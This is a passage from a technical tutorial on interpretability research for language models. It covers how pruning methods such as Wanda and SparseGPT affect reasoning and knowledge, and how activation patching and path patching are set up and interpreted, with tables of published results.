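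When weights are compared within each row, SparseGPT's score does slightly worse than Wanda's. This is expected, because SparseGPT's score assumes that the remaining weights will be updated to compensate for pruning, and here they are not. The advantage of comparing within rows may be specific to language models, since Sun and colleagues did not find it in image classifiers.

Updating the remaining weights after pruning with Wanda made little difference at 50% sparsity, where perplexity went from 7.26 to 7.32. It helped a little with the 2:4 pattern (11.53 to 10.89) and much more at 70% sparsity (84.50 to 29.65), although the model was still badly damaged at 70%.

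### Accuracy at 50% sparsity

The early results, all from 2023, seemed to show that half the weights of a large model could be removed with little loss in performance. The table gives WikiText perplexities at 50% sparsity, from Frantar and Alistarh for OPT and from Sun and colleagues for LLaMA.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | about 4,200 | 9.32 | – |
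| OPT-175B | 8.35 | about 43,000 | 8.21 | – |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |

Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models lose less when pruned, and they suspect that larger models have more parameters to spare. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-66B and LLaMA-65B are nearly the same size, yet SparseGPT left OPT-66B's perplexity unchanged and raised LLaMA-65B's by 28%. A likely reason is the amount of training, since more training probably puts more of a model's weights to use. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OPT models were trained on 180 billion tokens and LLaMA-33B on 1.4 trillion.

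Wanda and SparseGPT tie on these older models but not on recent reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) pruned the MLPs of Qwen3-32B and Seed-OSS-36B to the 2:4 pattern and averaged the models' scores on four benchmarks covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, instruction following and programming.

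| Method | MLP sparsity | Qwen3-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 71.68 | 73.86 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 60.27 | 65.18 |
| Wanda | 50% | 18.96 | 9.88 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 37.5% | 67.79 | 70.35 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 25% | 70.76 | 73.12 |

Wanda may have collapsed because the answers were long. Every token the model generates becomes input for the next, so small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. The 2:4 pattern alone doesn't explain the collapse, since with the same pattern on all of LLaMA-7B's layers, Wanda scored only two points below SparseGPT on Sun and colleagues' seven short benchmarks.

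SpenseGPT+ applies the 2:4 pattern to some MLP neurons and leaves the others dense. It chooses the dense ones with a score based on Wanda's and places them last in the column order, so that SparseGPT can use them to compensate for all the weights it deletes before reaching them. At 25% sparsity, the model loses less than one point. With the same number of neurons left dense, the score on the mathematics benchmark ranged from 8.89 to 76.67 depending on which neurons were chosen.

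### Where one-shot pruning breaks down

Very light pruning may not hurt reasoning. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used another language model to grade chains of thought on competition problems, and the score rose from 2.50 to 2.63 after Wanda removed 20% of the weights. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the difference is small and a model did the grading.

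Between 50% and 60% sparsity, reasoning models can begin to fail by never ending their chains of thought. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several reasoning models with SparseGPT and retested them on mathematics problems that the unpruned versions had solved. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share still solved fell from 91.7% at 50% sparsity to 77.8% at 60%. The share with chains of thought that never ended rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share with wrong final answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

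At 60% sparsity, 41% of these unfinished chains already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then went back over earlier steps until it ran out of tokens. Allowing four times as many tokens hardly improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the pruned models the unpruned model's reasoning up to the point where the unpruned model had stopped. The 7-billion-parameter model still gave the marker that ends the reasoning a probability above 0.9 at 60% sparsity, but only about 0.04 at 70%. Much of the accuracy loss at 60% came from failing to stop, so the accuracy figures alone don't show that pruning had removed the weights that do the mathematics.

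One-shot pruning ruins most models by 70% sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared one-shot pruning with their own method, ETAPS, which alternates pruning with training. These are their results for LLaMA-2-7B, with accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Sparsity | Wanda perplexity | SparseGPT perplexity | ETAPS perplexity | SparseGPT accuracy | ETAPS accuracy |
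|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| 70% | 77.08 | 27.77 | 10.99 | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119.4 | 14.17 | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 20.98 | 32.2% | 38.8% |

ETAPS removes weights in 32 stages, with large cuts early and small ones late. Between cuts, it trains a small set of adjustments to the surviving weights, so each decision uses a model that has already adapted to the previous cuts. It ranks weights for the next cut by their size times the average size of the gradient of the prediction loss. Training after a single large cut also helps, but less. At 90% sparsity, SparseGPT followed by the best recovery method tested reached a perplexity of 30.67.

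ETAPS had the lowest perplexity at every sparsity from 50% to 99%, but it trained on 32,768 text segments, while the one-shot methods used 128. At 50% sparsity, ordinary fine-tuning after pruning recovers most of the lost accuracy. Using four GPUs for three days, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Wanda-pruned LLaMA-7B and raised its average accuracy from 54.2% to 58.2%, compared with 60.0% for the unpruned model. Above about 60% sparsity, gradual pruning is the better choice if there is enough compute for the training, although ETAPS at 70% still doubles the perplexity and loses 11 points of accuracy.

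Training also makes pruning less useful for understanding a model, because the more the surviving weights change, the less we can learn from the pruned model about how the original worked.

### Unequal sparsity and other objectives

In their standard form, Wanda and SparseGPT remove the same share of weights from every layer. ETAPS instead ranks the weights of the whole model together, so some layers can lose more than others. Frantar and Alistarh tried leaving a third of the layers dense and applying the 2:4 pattern to the rest. The two largest models they tried did best when the last third was left dense, so later layers seem more sensitive to pruning. OWL, a later method, varied the sparsity of every layer. Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *MOONSHOT* that it cut Wanda's perplexity by 71% at 70% sparsity. A 71% cut from the perplexity of 84.50 that Sun and colleagues report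 for LLaMA-7B would still leave it at about 24.

*PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) sets each layer's sparsity from the 99th percentile of its activations, keeping it within five percentage points of the target. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, this lowered perplexity to 10.96, from 12.92 with uniform Wanda. Perplexity improved by 0.03 on LLaMA-3-8B and did not improve on Mistral-7B. Wider limits raised perplexity, which reached 31.58 when layers could differ from the target by up to 20 points.

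The LLaMA-2-7B result is doubtful because of its baseline. Sun and colleagues reported a perplexity of 6.42 for uniform Wanda on the same model at the same sparsity, far better than the best PALS result, even though PALS is meant to improve on Wanda. Jamshidi and Shvets rank weights across a whole layer instead of within rows, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since it raised Wanda's perplexity by only 0.7 points on LLaMA-7B. Their formula also adds the importance term to the target sparsity, which would prune layers with large activations more, but their text says these layers are pruned less.

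Other methods also consider how a deletion affects the model's predictions, which reconstruction error ignores. Afriat and colleagues compared reconstruction error with an estimate of the change in training loss. For a change $\delta w$ to a layer's weights, the estimate is

$$\delta w^\top \Big( \tfrac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top \Big)\, \delta w,$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on training sample $n$. Neither objective always won. On Llama-3.2-1B at 50% sparsity, switching from reconstruction error to this estimate raised SparseGPT's perplexity from 27.15 to 29.14 but lowered Wanda's from 35.71 to 30.48. MOONSHOT minimises both together. It lowered perplexity by more than 20% for both methods at 60% sparsity and with the 2:4 pattern.

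*Wanda++* (Yang, Zhen et al., 2025) uses gradients without backpropagating through the whole model. Its score is $(\alpha G_{ij} + \|X_j\|_2)\,|W_{ij}|$, where $G_{ij}$ measures how strongly the weight affects the size of its transformer layer's output, and $\alpha$ is 100. It then makes small updates to the layer's weights to bring the layer's output closer to the original. With the 2:4 pattern, perplexity was 7% to 20% lower than Wanda's on four LLaMA models. The gains were smaller for unstructured pruning, and the weight updates contributed more to them than the new score did.

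### Choosing the calibration data

Wanda needs very little calibration text. Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.66 with one segment of C4 and 7.26 with the usual 128. SparseGPT needs more, probably because it estimates how every pair of inputs varies together, while Wanda estimates only one number per input.

The kind of calibration text also matters, because a score measures a weight's effect only on that text. In the three-weight row, $H_{33}$ is 1 and Wanda deletes the third weight. Suppose the third input is usually twice as large on proofs. If the calibration text were all proofs, $H_{33}$ would be 4 and deleting the third weight would add an error of 36 instead of 9, so Wanda would delete the first weight instead.

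Web text is therefore a poor choice of calibration data for reasoning models, which mostly process their own chains of thought. C4 contains hardly any similar text, and *OBC-Prune* (2026) attributes part of these models' fragility under pruning to this mismatch. It also cites evidence that the choice of calibration data matters about as much as the choice of pruning algorithm. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) proposes calibrating on the model's own chains of thought.

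*Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that calibrating on worked mathematics raised accuracy on hard mathematics benchmarks by 7 to 8% over pre-training text, but did not help on other subjects. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning gave the best results on every benchmark except AIME, a mathematics competition. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave 35.1% accuracy, 10.7 points higher than worked mathematics. For a reasoning model, its own output on a mixture of subjects is therefore the best default. Good data isn't enough on its own, because Lee and colleagues calibrated on reasoning traces and performance still collapsed with Wanda.

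### What perplexity hides

Jin and colleagues asked whether pruning affects all abilities equally. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with SparseGPT and found the highest sparsity at which accuracy stayed within 5% of the unpruned model's.

| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answer web search questions from memory | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with the evidence supplied | 50% |
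| Answer Google search questions with the evidence supplied | 60% |
| Give a made-up answer that the supplied text states as fact | 70% |
| Learn a linear classifier from examples in the prompt | 60% |

As sparsity increased, models lost the ability to recall facts well before the ability to use information in the prompt. Perplexity is a poor indicator of this loss. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), the LLM-KICK benchmark showed large losses on knowledge tasks at 25–30% sparsity, while perplexity hardly rose. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that perplexity doesn't track damage to known circuits either.

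Later studies disagreed about whether knowledge is really the first thing to go. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, blame the disagreement on studies that vary the task, the answer format and the kind of damage all at once. They varied these separately, with 16 tasks, four answer formats and eight models. They damaged each model in several random ways, such as adding noise or deleting random weights, and also with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which stores weights at lower precision. They modelled the share of above-chance accuracy left in task $m$ at damage level $d$ as

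$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)},$$

where $h(d)$ is the overall strength of the damage and $n_m$ is the fragility of the task. If a task with fragility 1 keeps 80% of its accuracy, a task with fragility 3 keeps $0.8^3$, or 51%.

Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage, with a median correlation of 0.875 between the order under the three compression methods and the order under random damage. A task failed sooner if the unpruned model had only narrowly preferred the right answer, if the answer was a rare word or name, or if the model had to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Knowledge tasks failed at different points. Recalling the capitals of well-known countries was among the last to fail, while general knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task. Jin and colleagues' result partly holds, because they scored answers from memory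 and answers from supplied text in the same way, so the answer format can't explain the difference between them.

This makes it hard to locate an ability by pruning. Random damage destroys much the same behaviours first, so the early loss of a behaviour may show only that it was fragile, not that the deleted weights carried it. Wang and Bagci's finding covers short answers. The order in which behaviours disappeared was less stable on reasoning, programming and other long tasks, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

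*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a model that was asked when the Azores were discovered. It wrote "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterward. The pruned model could still pick the correct date from a list, and the first token of the original answer had fallen only to third among its predictions. A multiple-choice test would have missed this change.

### Checking a pruned model

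1. Count the zeros in every matrix, and check the pattern if the hardware needs one. Fine-tuning can fill deleted weights back in unless the code holds the mask fixed.
2. Measure perplexity before and after pruning, with the same code and on text from a different source than the calibration data. Compare the result with published figures for the same model, method and sparsity. A baseline twice as high as the published one, as in PALS, points to a fault in the set-up.
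3. Test the model in the form in which people will use it. If it has to write answers, don't rely on multiple choice. Include questions with rare answers, and ask some questions both with and without the evidence in the prompt.
4. For a reasoning model, count wrong answers and unfinished answers separately, and check whether the unfinished ones already contain the right answer.
5. To estimate losses on short tasks that are too many to test, use Wang and Bagci's shortcut. Measure accuracy on four fixed tasks, solve for $h$, and predict the rest from fragilities measured under random damage. Their median error was about 12 percentage points for Wanda and SparseGPT, against 20 or more if one assumes that every task declines equally.
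6. Repeat the pruning with a different sample of calibration text, and again with randomly chosen weights, at a sparsity that does similar overall damage. If a behaviour fails just as early under random deletion, its loss is not evidence that the importance score found the weights behind it.

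## Running an activation-patching experiment

A pruned model can lose a behaviour even if the deleted weights had little to do with that behaviour. Activation patching gives more specific evidence because the experimenter chooses which part of the model to change and which difference between two prompts to test.

### Where the method comes from

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the parts of a language model like the aspirin, as intermediate steps between the prompt and the output. In their example, the model continues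 "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. If "man" replaces "nurse", the figures become 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it takes when the prompt says "man". They ran a similar test on attention heads, using sentences in which "she" changes to "he". In GPT-2 small, altering 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as altering all of them.

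*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of swap, called an *interchange intervention*, to test a hypothesis about a network's algorithm. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two at a particular location. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the value at that location, and inserts it at the same location in a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 9, and if it held the whole sum, the output would be 15. All three outcomes show that the location affects the output, but only 12 supports the hypothesis.

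In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied factual recall with a version of patching they called *causal tracing*. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the subject's token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), then restored one clean activation at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

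Attempts to repeat this had mixed results. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, but attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used the original settings and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported.

### Three runs and one number

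The basic experiment takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered value, and record the output.

The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest and averages over many pairs of prompts. The usual measure is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

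$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference.

Take an invented case from the indirect object task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave". In every run, the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run and −3.0 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one head's clean output brings it to 0.6. The effect is

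$$\frac{0.6 - (-3.0)}{3.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{3.6}{6.0} = 0.6 .$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Effects can fall outside this range. If the patch had lowered the logit difference to −3.6, the effect would be −0.1, and the head's clean output would have moved the model away from the right answer. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. Dividing by a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs turns tiny changes into large effects, so it makes sense to discard pairs that the model barely distinguishes.

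Very different changes in the logits can give the same measured effect. Suppose that in the corrupted run the logit is 12 for Mary, the right answer, and 15 for John. A patch that raises Mary's logit to 15.6 has an effect of 0.6. So does a patch that lowers Mary's to 11 and John's to 10.4. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the second case can easily happen, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, and general damage to the model will lower that probability. They advise checking the two answers separately.

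### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching reveals only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, as with the Merkel and Biden prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, therefore says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task.

For the indirect object task, Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a sentence of the form "John and Mary … John".

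| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The other name occurs twice | The indirect object's name and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The names trade places throughout | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Signals that a name has occurred before |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All the components that the task depends on |

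They recommend small changes when looking for components, because these help show what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

The wrong choice of setup can hide a component completely. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2-7B assembles a word from its pieces. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" produced nearly the same internal representation as the whole word, but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" did not. They made thousands of such pairs and copied activations from the successful split into the failed one, at the position of the second piece. They scored each patch by how far it moved the result towards the normal representation of the successful word.

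For pairs that shared the second piece, such as "po-or" and "err-or", restoring the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that shared the first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", the same patch closed 1%, while restoring the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention brings information from the first piece to the second, so when the first pieces are the same, the attention output is nearly the same in both runs and patching it changes almost nothing. If Busigin and Pinter had tested only the second set of pairs, they would have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

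Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found a smaller difference of this kind in Qwen3-4B. When the model chose between earlier and later rewards, the strongest MLP effects were in layers 31 to 35. When it classified time horizons, patching also identified MLPs in layers 8 to 11. Attention in layer 24 mattered in both tasks.

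The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, so that their positions match. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied four ways of corrupting text but patched only the two that preserved its length. With prompts of different lengths, patching would have put one word's activations into another word's position.

### Replacing tokens or adding noise

*Token replacement* swaps key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". *Gaussian noise*, which Meng and colleagues used, adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key words, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Noise doesn't need a second prompt, so it works even when no similar word has the right number of tokens. But the model wasn't trained on such embeddings, and the noisy prompt has no definite wrong answer to use in the logit difference. The result also depends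 on the amount of noise. With slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

Zhang and Nanda compared corruption by noise and by token replacement on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal lengths and different answers, and used each prompt once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. At the last token of the subject, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, so the case for locating facts in these layers looks much weaker with token replacement.

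Token replacement sometimes gives a higher peak than noise. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

They also tried to recover the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They corrupted the second occurrence of the subject's name, by replacing it with the other name or adding noise, then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The table also includes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from those in the clean run.

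| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
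| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, but much of that circuit is missing from the table. No combination detected more than one of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0).

Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the first two names instead, replacing them with random names or adding noise, and left the later name alone. Five of the six combinations now detected all three name movers, and none detected the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention. With token replacement, the S-inhibition heads go undetected because restoring one can only steer the name movers towards a name in the prompt, and the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary". In the first experiment, both names were still in the prompt, so restoring an S-inhibition head could steer the name movers back to "Mary".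 Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words in turn.

They also give some evidence that noise disrupts the circuit rather than just removing information from it. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the indirect object. After token replacement, they attended just as strongly to the name that had become the right answer. After noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement (an effect of 1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

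Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested no model above 6 billion parameters. They recommend token replacement wherever possible, and most later researchers agree. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few researchers still used noise, and the 2026 studies of word pieces and multiple-choice questions both use paired prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also uses paired prompts, starting from "The number of a's in apple is" and changing the word, the letter, or both.

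### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and apart from the final rescaling, the logits are a linear function of that stream. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference therefore adds about 1 whatever the other components are doing. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally, which helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John.

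How much a given increase in a logit raises the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%. If effects are measured in probability, the same head can therefore look trivial in one experiment and decisive in another.

Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. After token replacement in the indirect object task, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to score below about −0.027 to count as detected. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so the experiment missed it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with random ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. They detected neither of the negative name movers using probability, but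 could still detect them using the logit difference.

KL divergence suits cases where no single wrong answer is the obvious comparison. The patching effect is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}),$$

where each $P$ is the model's distribution over next tokens. It counts every departure from the clean output, including changes that have nothing to do with the task. Accuracy is a poor choice when searching for components, because many of them contribute a little each, and accuracy credits only the one that happens to tip the model over to the right answer. It is more useful for checking a finished circuit.

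Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes almost no extra work once the runs are done, and trusting the logit difference most when their results differ. However, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still scores attention heads by how much they change the probability of the right word.

### How many layers, and which positions

Restoring one layer at a time often gives small effects, so some researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda tested whether this has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer separately. They corrupted the factual prompts with noise and measured the effect on probability, as in the original causal tracing. The peak effect was 1.40 times the sum of the window's single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak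 at layer 15.

One possible reason is that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. Another is that the layers together do something that none of them does alone. Busigin and Pinter found a similar interaction between attention heads. Restoring head 27 of layer 1 closed 17% of the gap, and restoring heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but restoring all three closed 39%. A result for a window is therefore evidence about the whole window and can't be attributed to its middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first. Researchers still use wide blocks when a full search would take a lot of compute. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patched Llama in blocks of eight layers and Qwen in blocks of nine.

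An experimenter can also restore a component at every token position or at only one. Patching one position at a time shows where in the sentence the model holds the information, but the result can depend on the measure. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and compared the total at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio of last to middle was 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, and a ratio below 1 means the middle tokens had the larger total effect. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last token therefore depends partly on their choice of probability.

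*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching by position to find where a model stores the rhyme it will need for the next line of verse. In one example, the clean line ended in "bliss" and the corrupted line in "joy". Inserting an activation from the last word of the "joy" line into the "bliss" run made the model end its next line with "toy". The effect at the last word peaked at 0.48 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (95% interval 0.25 to 0.72) and at 0.74 in the 32-billion-parameter model (0.55 to 0.93). Patches at the line break had no clear effect in any model. The intervals are wide because the study used only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples from each. Many patching studies use few prompts, and an interval shows how much the result depends on which prompts were used.

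### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

The rhyme example patches in the opposite direction from the three-run procedure, because it inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Researchers call this *noising*, and they call restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run *denoising*. Neither name implies Gaussian noise. For noising, the numerator of the effect becomes $LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}$, so an effect of 1 means the patch lowered $LD$ as much as corrupting the whole prompt did.

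Heimersheim and Nanda used imaginary circuits to show that the two directions can give opposite results. They call a circuit that needs both A and B an AND gate, and one that needs only one of them an OR gate. In the full version of these circuits, A and B feed a third component, C, which is the only one that affects the output directly, and the corrupted prompt makes both A and B wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate, in which the contributions of A and B add up. The table gives the effects, assuming that A supplies a third of the total in the ADDER gate.

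| Gate | Restore A | Restore B | Restore C | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Corrupt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Restoring clean activations misses A and B in the AND gate, and inserting corrupted activations misses them in the OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves the general result for circuits made of these gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the difference to classify connections. A connection that matters only when corrupted belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both directions belongs to an ADDER gate.

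Real models contain approximate versions of these gates. When one head depends on another's output, the two can behave like an AND gate. The name movers and their backups behave more like an OR gate, so corrupting the name movers understates their importance. Zhang and Nanda only restored clean activations, so their results don't show which heads they would have found by patching in the opposite direction.

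A narrower corrupted prompt can also reveal the hidden parts of an AND gate. If the change to the prompt makes A wrong but leaves B right, restoring A alone brings back the answer. Patching in both directions and using more than one corrupted prompt is the surest approach.

### What one positive result supports

If the head's effect of 0.6 holds on average over a few hundred sentences, a researcher can say that, on sentences like these, its output carries information that differs between "John gave" and "Mary gave". The researcher can also say that restoring this output alone moves the logit difference, on average, 60% of the way back to its clean value.

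That doesn't mean the head worked out the information itself. Like the neuron that predicts "Prize", it may depend on an earlier head. To find out which components feed it, researchers use path patching, which limits a patch to the connection between two components. The result also doesn't mean the model needs the head, which researchers test by patching in the opposite direction.

The effect might not be specific to the task either. Busigin and Pinter checked this by patching the same attention output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word to assemble. On a measure that suited both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these phrases and 50.8% for split words. Without this control, the split-word result could have meant only that the attention output passes on whatever came before.

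A single effect also doesn't show what information the head carries. It might be the name "Mary" or the position of the name to copy. The corrupted prompt "Mary and John … Mary" helps to separate these, because it changes the indirect object's name but not its position. If the head carries only the position, restoring its clean output on this prompt should have no effect. Geiger and colleagues ask for this kind of prediction, which the result can contradict, whereas a search for large effects doesn't test a specific prediction.

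A patching result can't show that a component's weights store a fact, or that a pruning method should keep them. Meng and colleagues tested storage separately, by editing the weights of one middle-layer MLP and checking whether the model's answer changed.

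## Searching a whole model for the components that matter

In the last section, the experimenter usually had some idea where to look. Without one, the obvious approach is to patch everything, which takes more compute than most researchers have.

### What it costs to patch everything

Each exact measurement needs its own forward pass (one run of the model on one prompt). The table shows how many passes one pair of prompts needs if each patch covers every token position at once. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

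| Unit to patch | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 | 1,056 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Connections | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |

A transformer has so many connections, or *edges*, because every component takes the sum of all earlier outputs as input. In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer has three inputs (query, key and value), and each receives 144 earlier outputs, including the embeddings.

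Patching 156 components takes little compute, but patching every edge over 100 pairs of prompts takes 3.2 million passes for GPT-2 small and 159 million for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing each token position separately multiplies the number of passes again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations for one 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

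### Patching a single connection

Suppose we know that S-inhibition head 8.6 matters for the indirect object task, and we want to know whether it works through name mover 9.9. Patching the head's output can't tell us, because every later component reads the altered output. *Path patching* changes only what one component, the *receiver*, reads from another, the *sender*. Since the receiver's input is a sum, we can swap one term:

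$$x_r' = x_r - o_s + \tilde o_s,$$

where $x_r$ is the receiver's input in the clean run, $o_s$ is the sender's clean output, and $\tilde o_s$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again and give the receiver the input $x_r'$. All other components still read the sender's clean output, so those between the sender and the receiver keep their clean values.
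3. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

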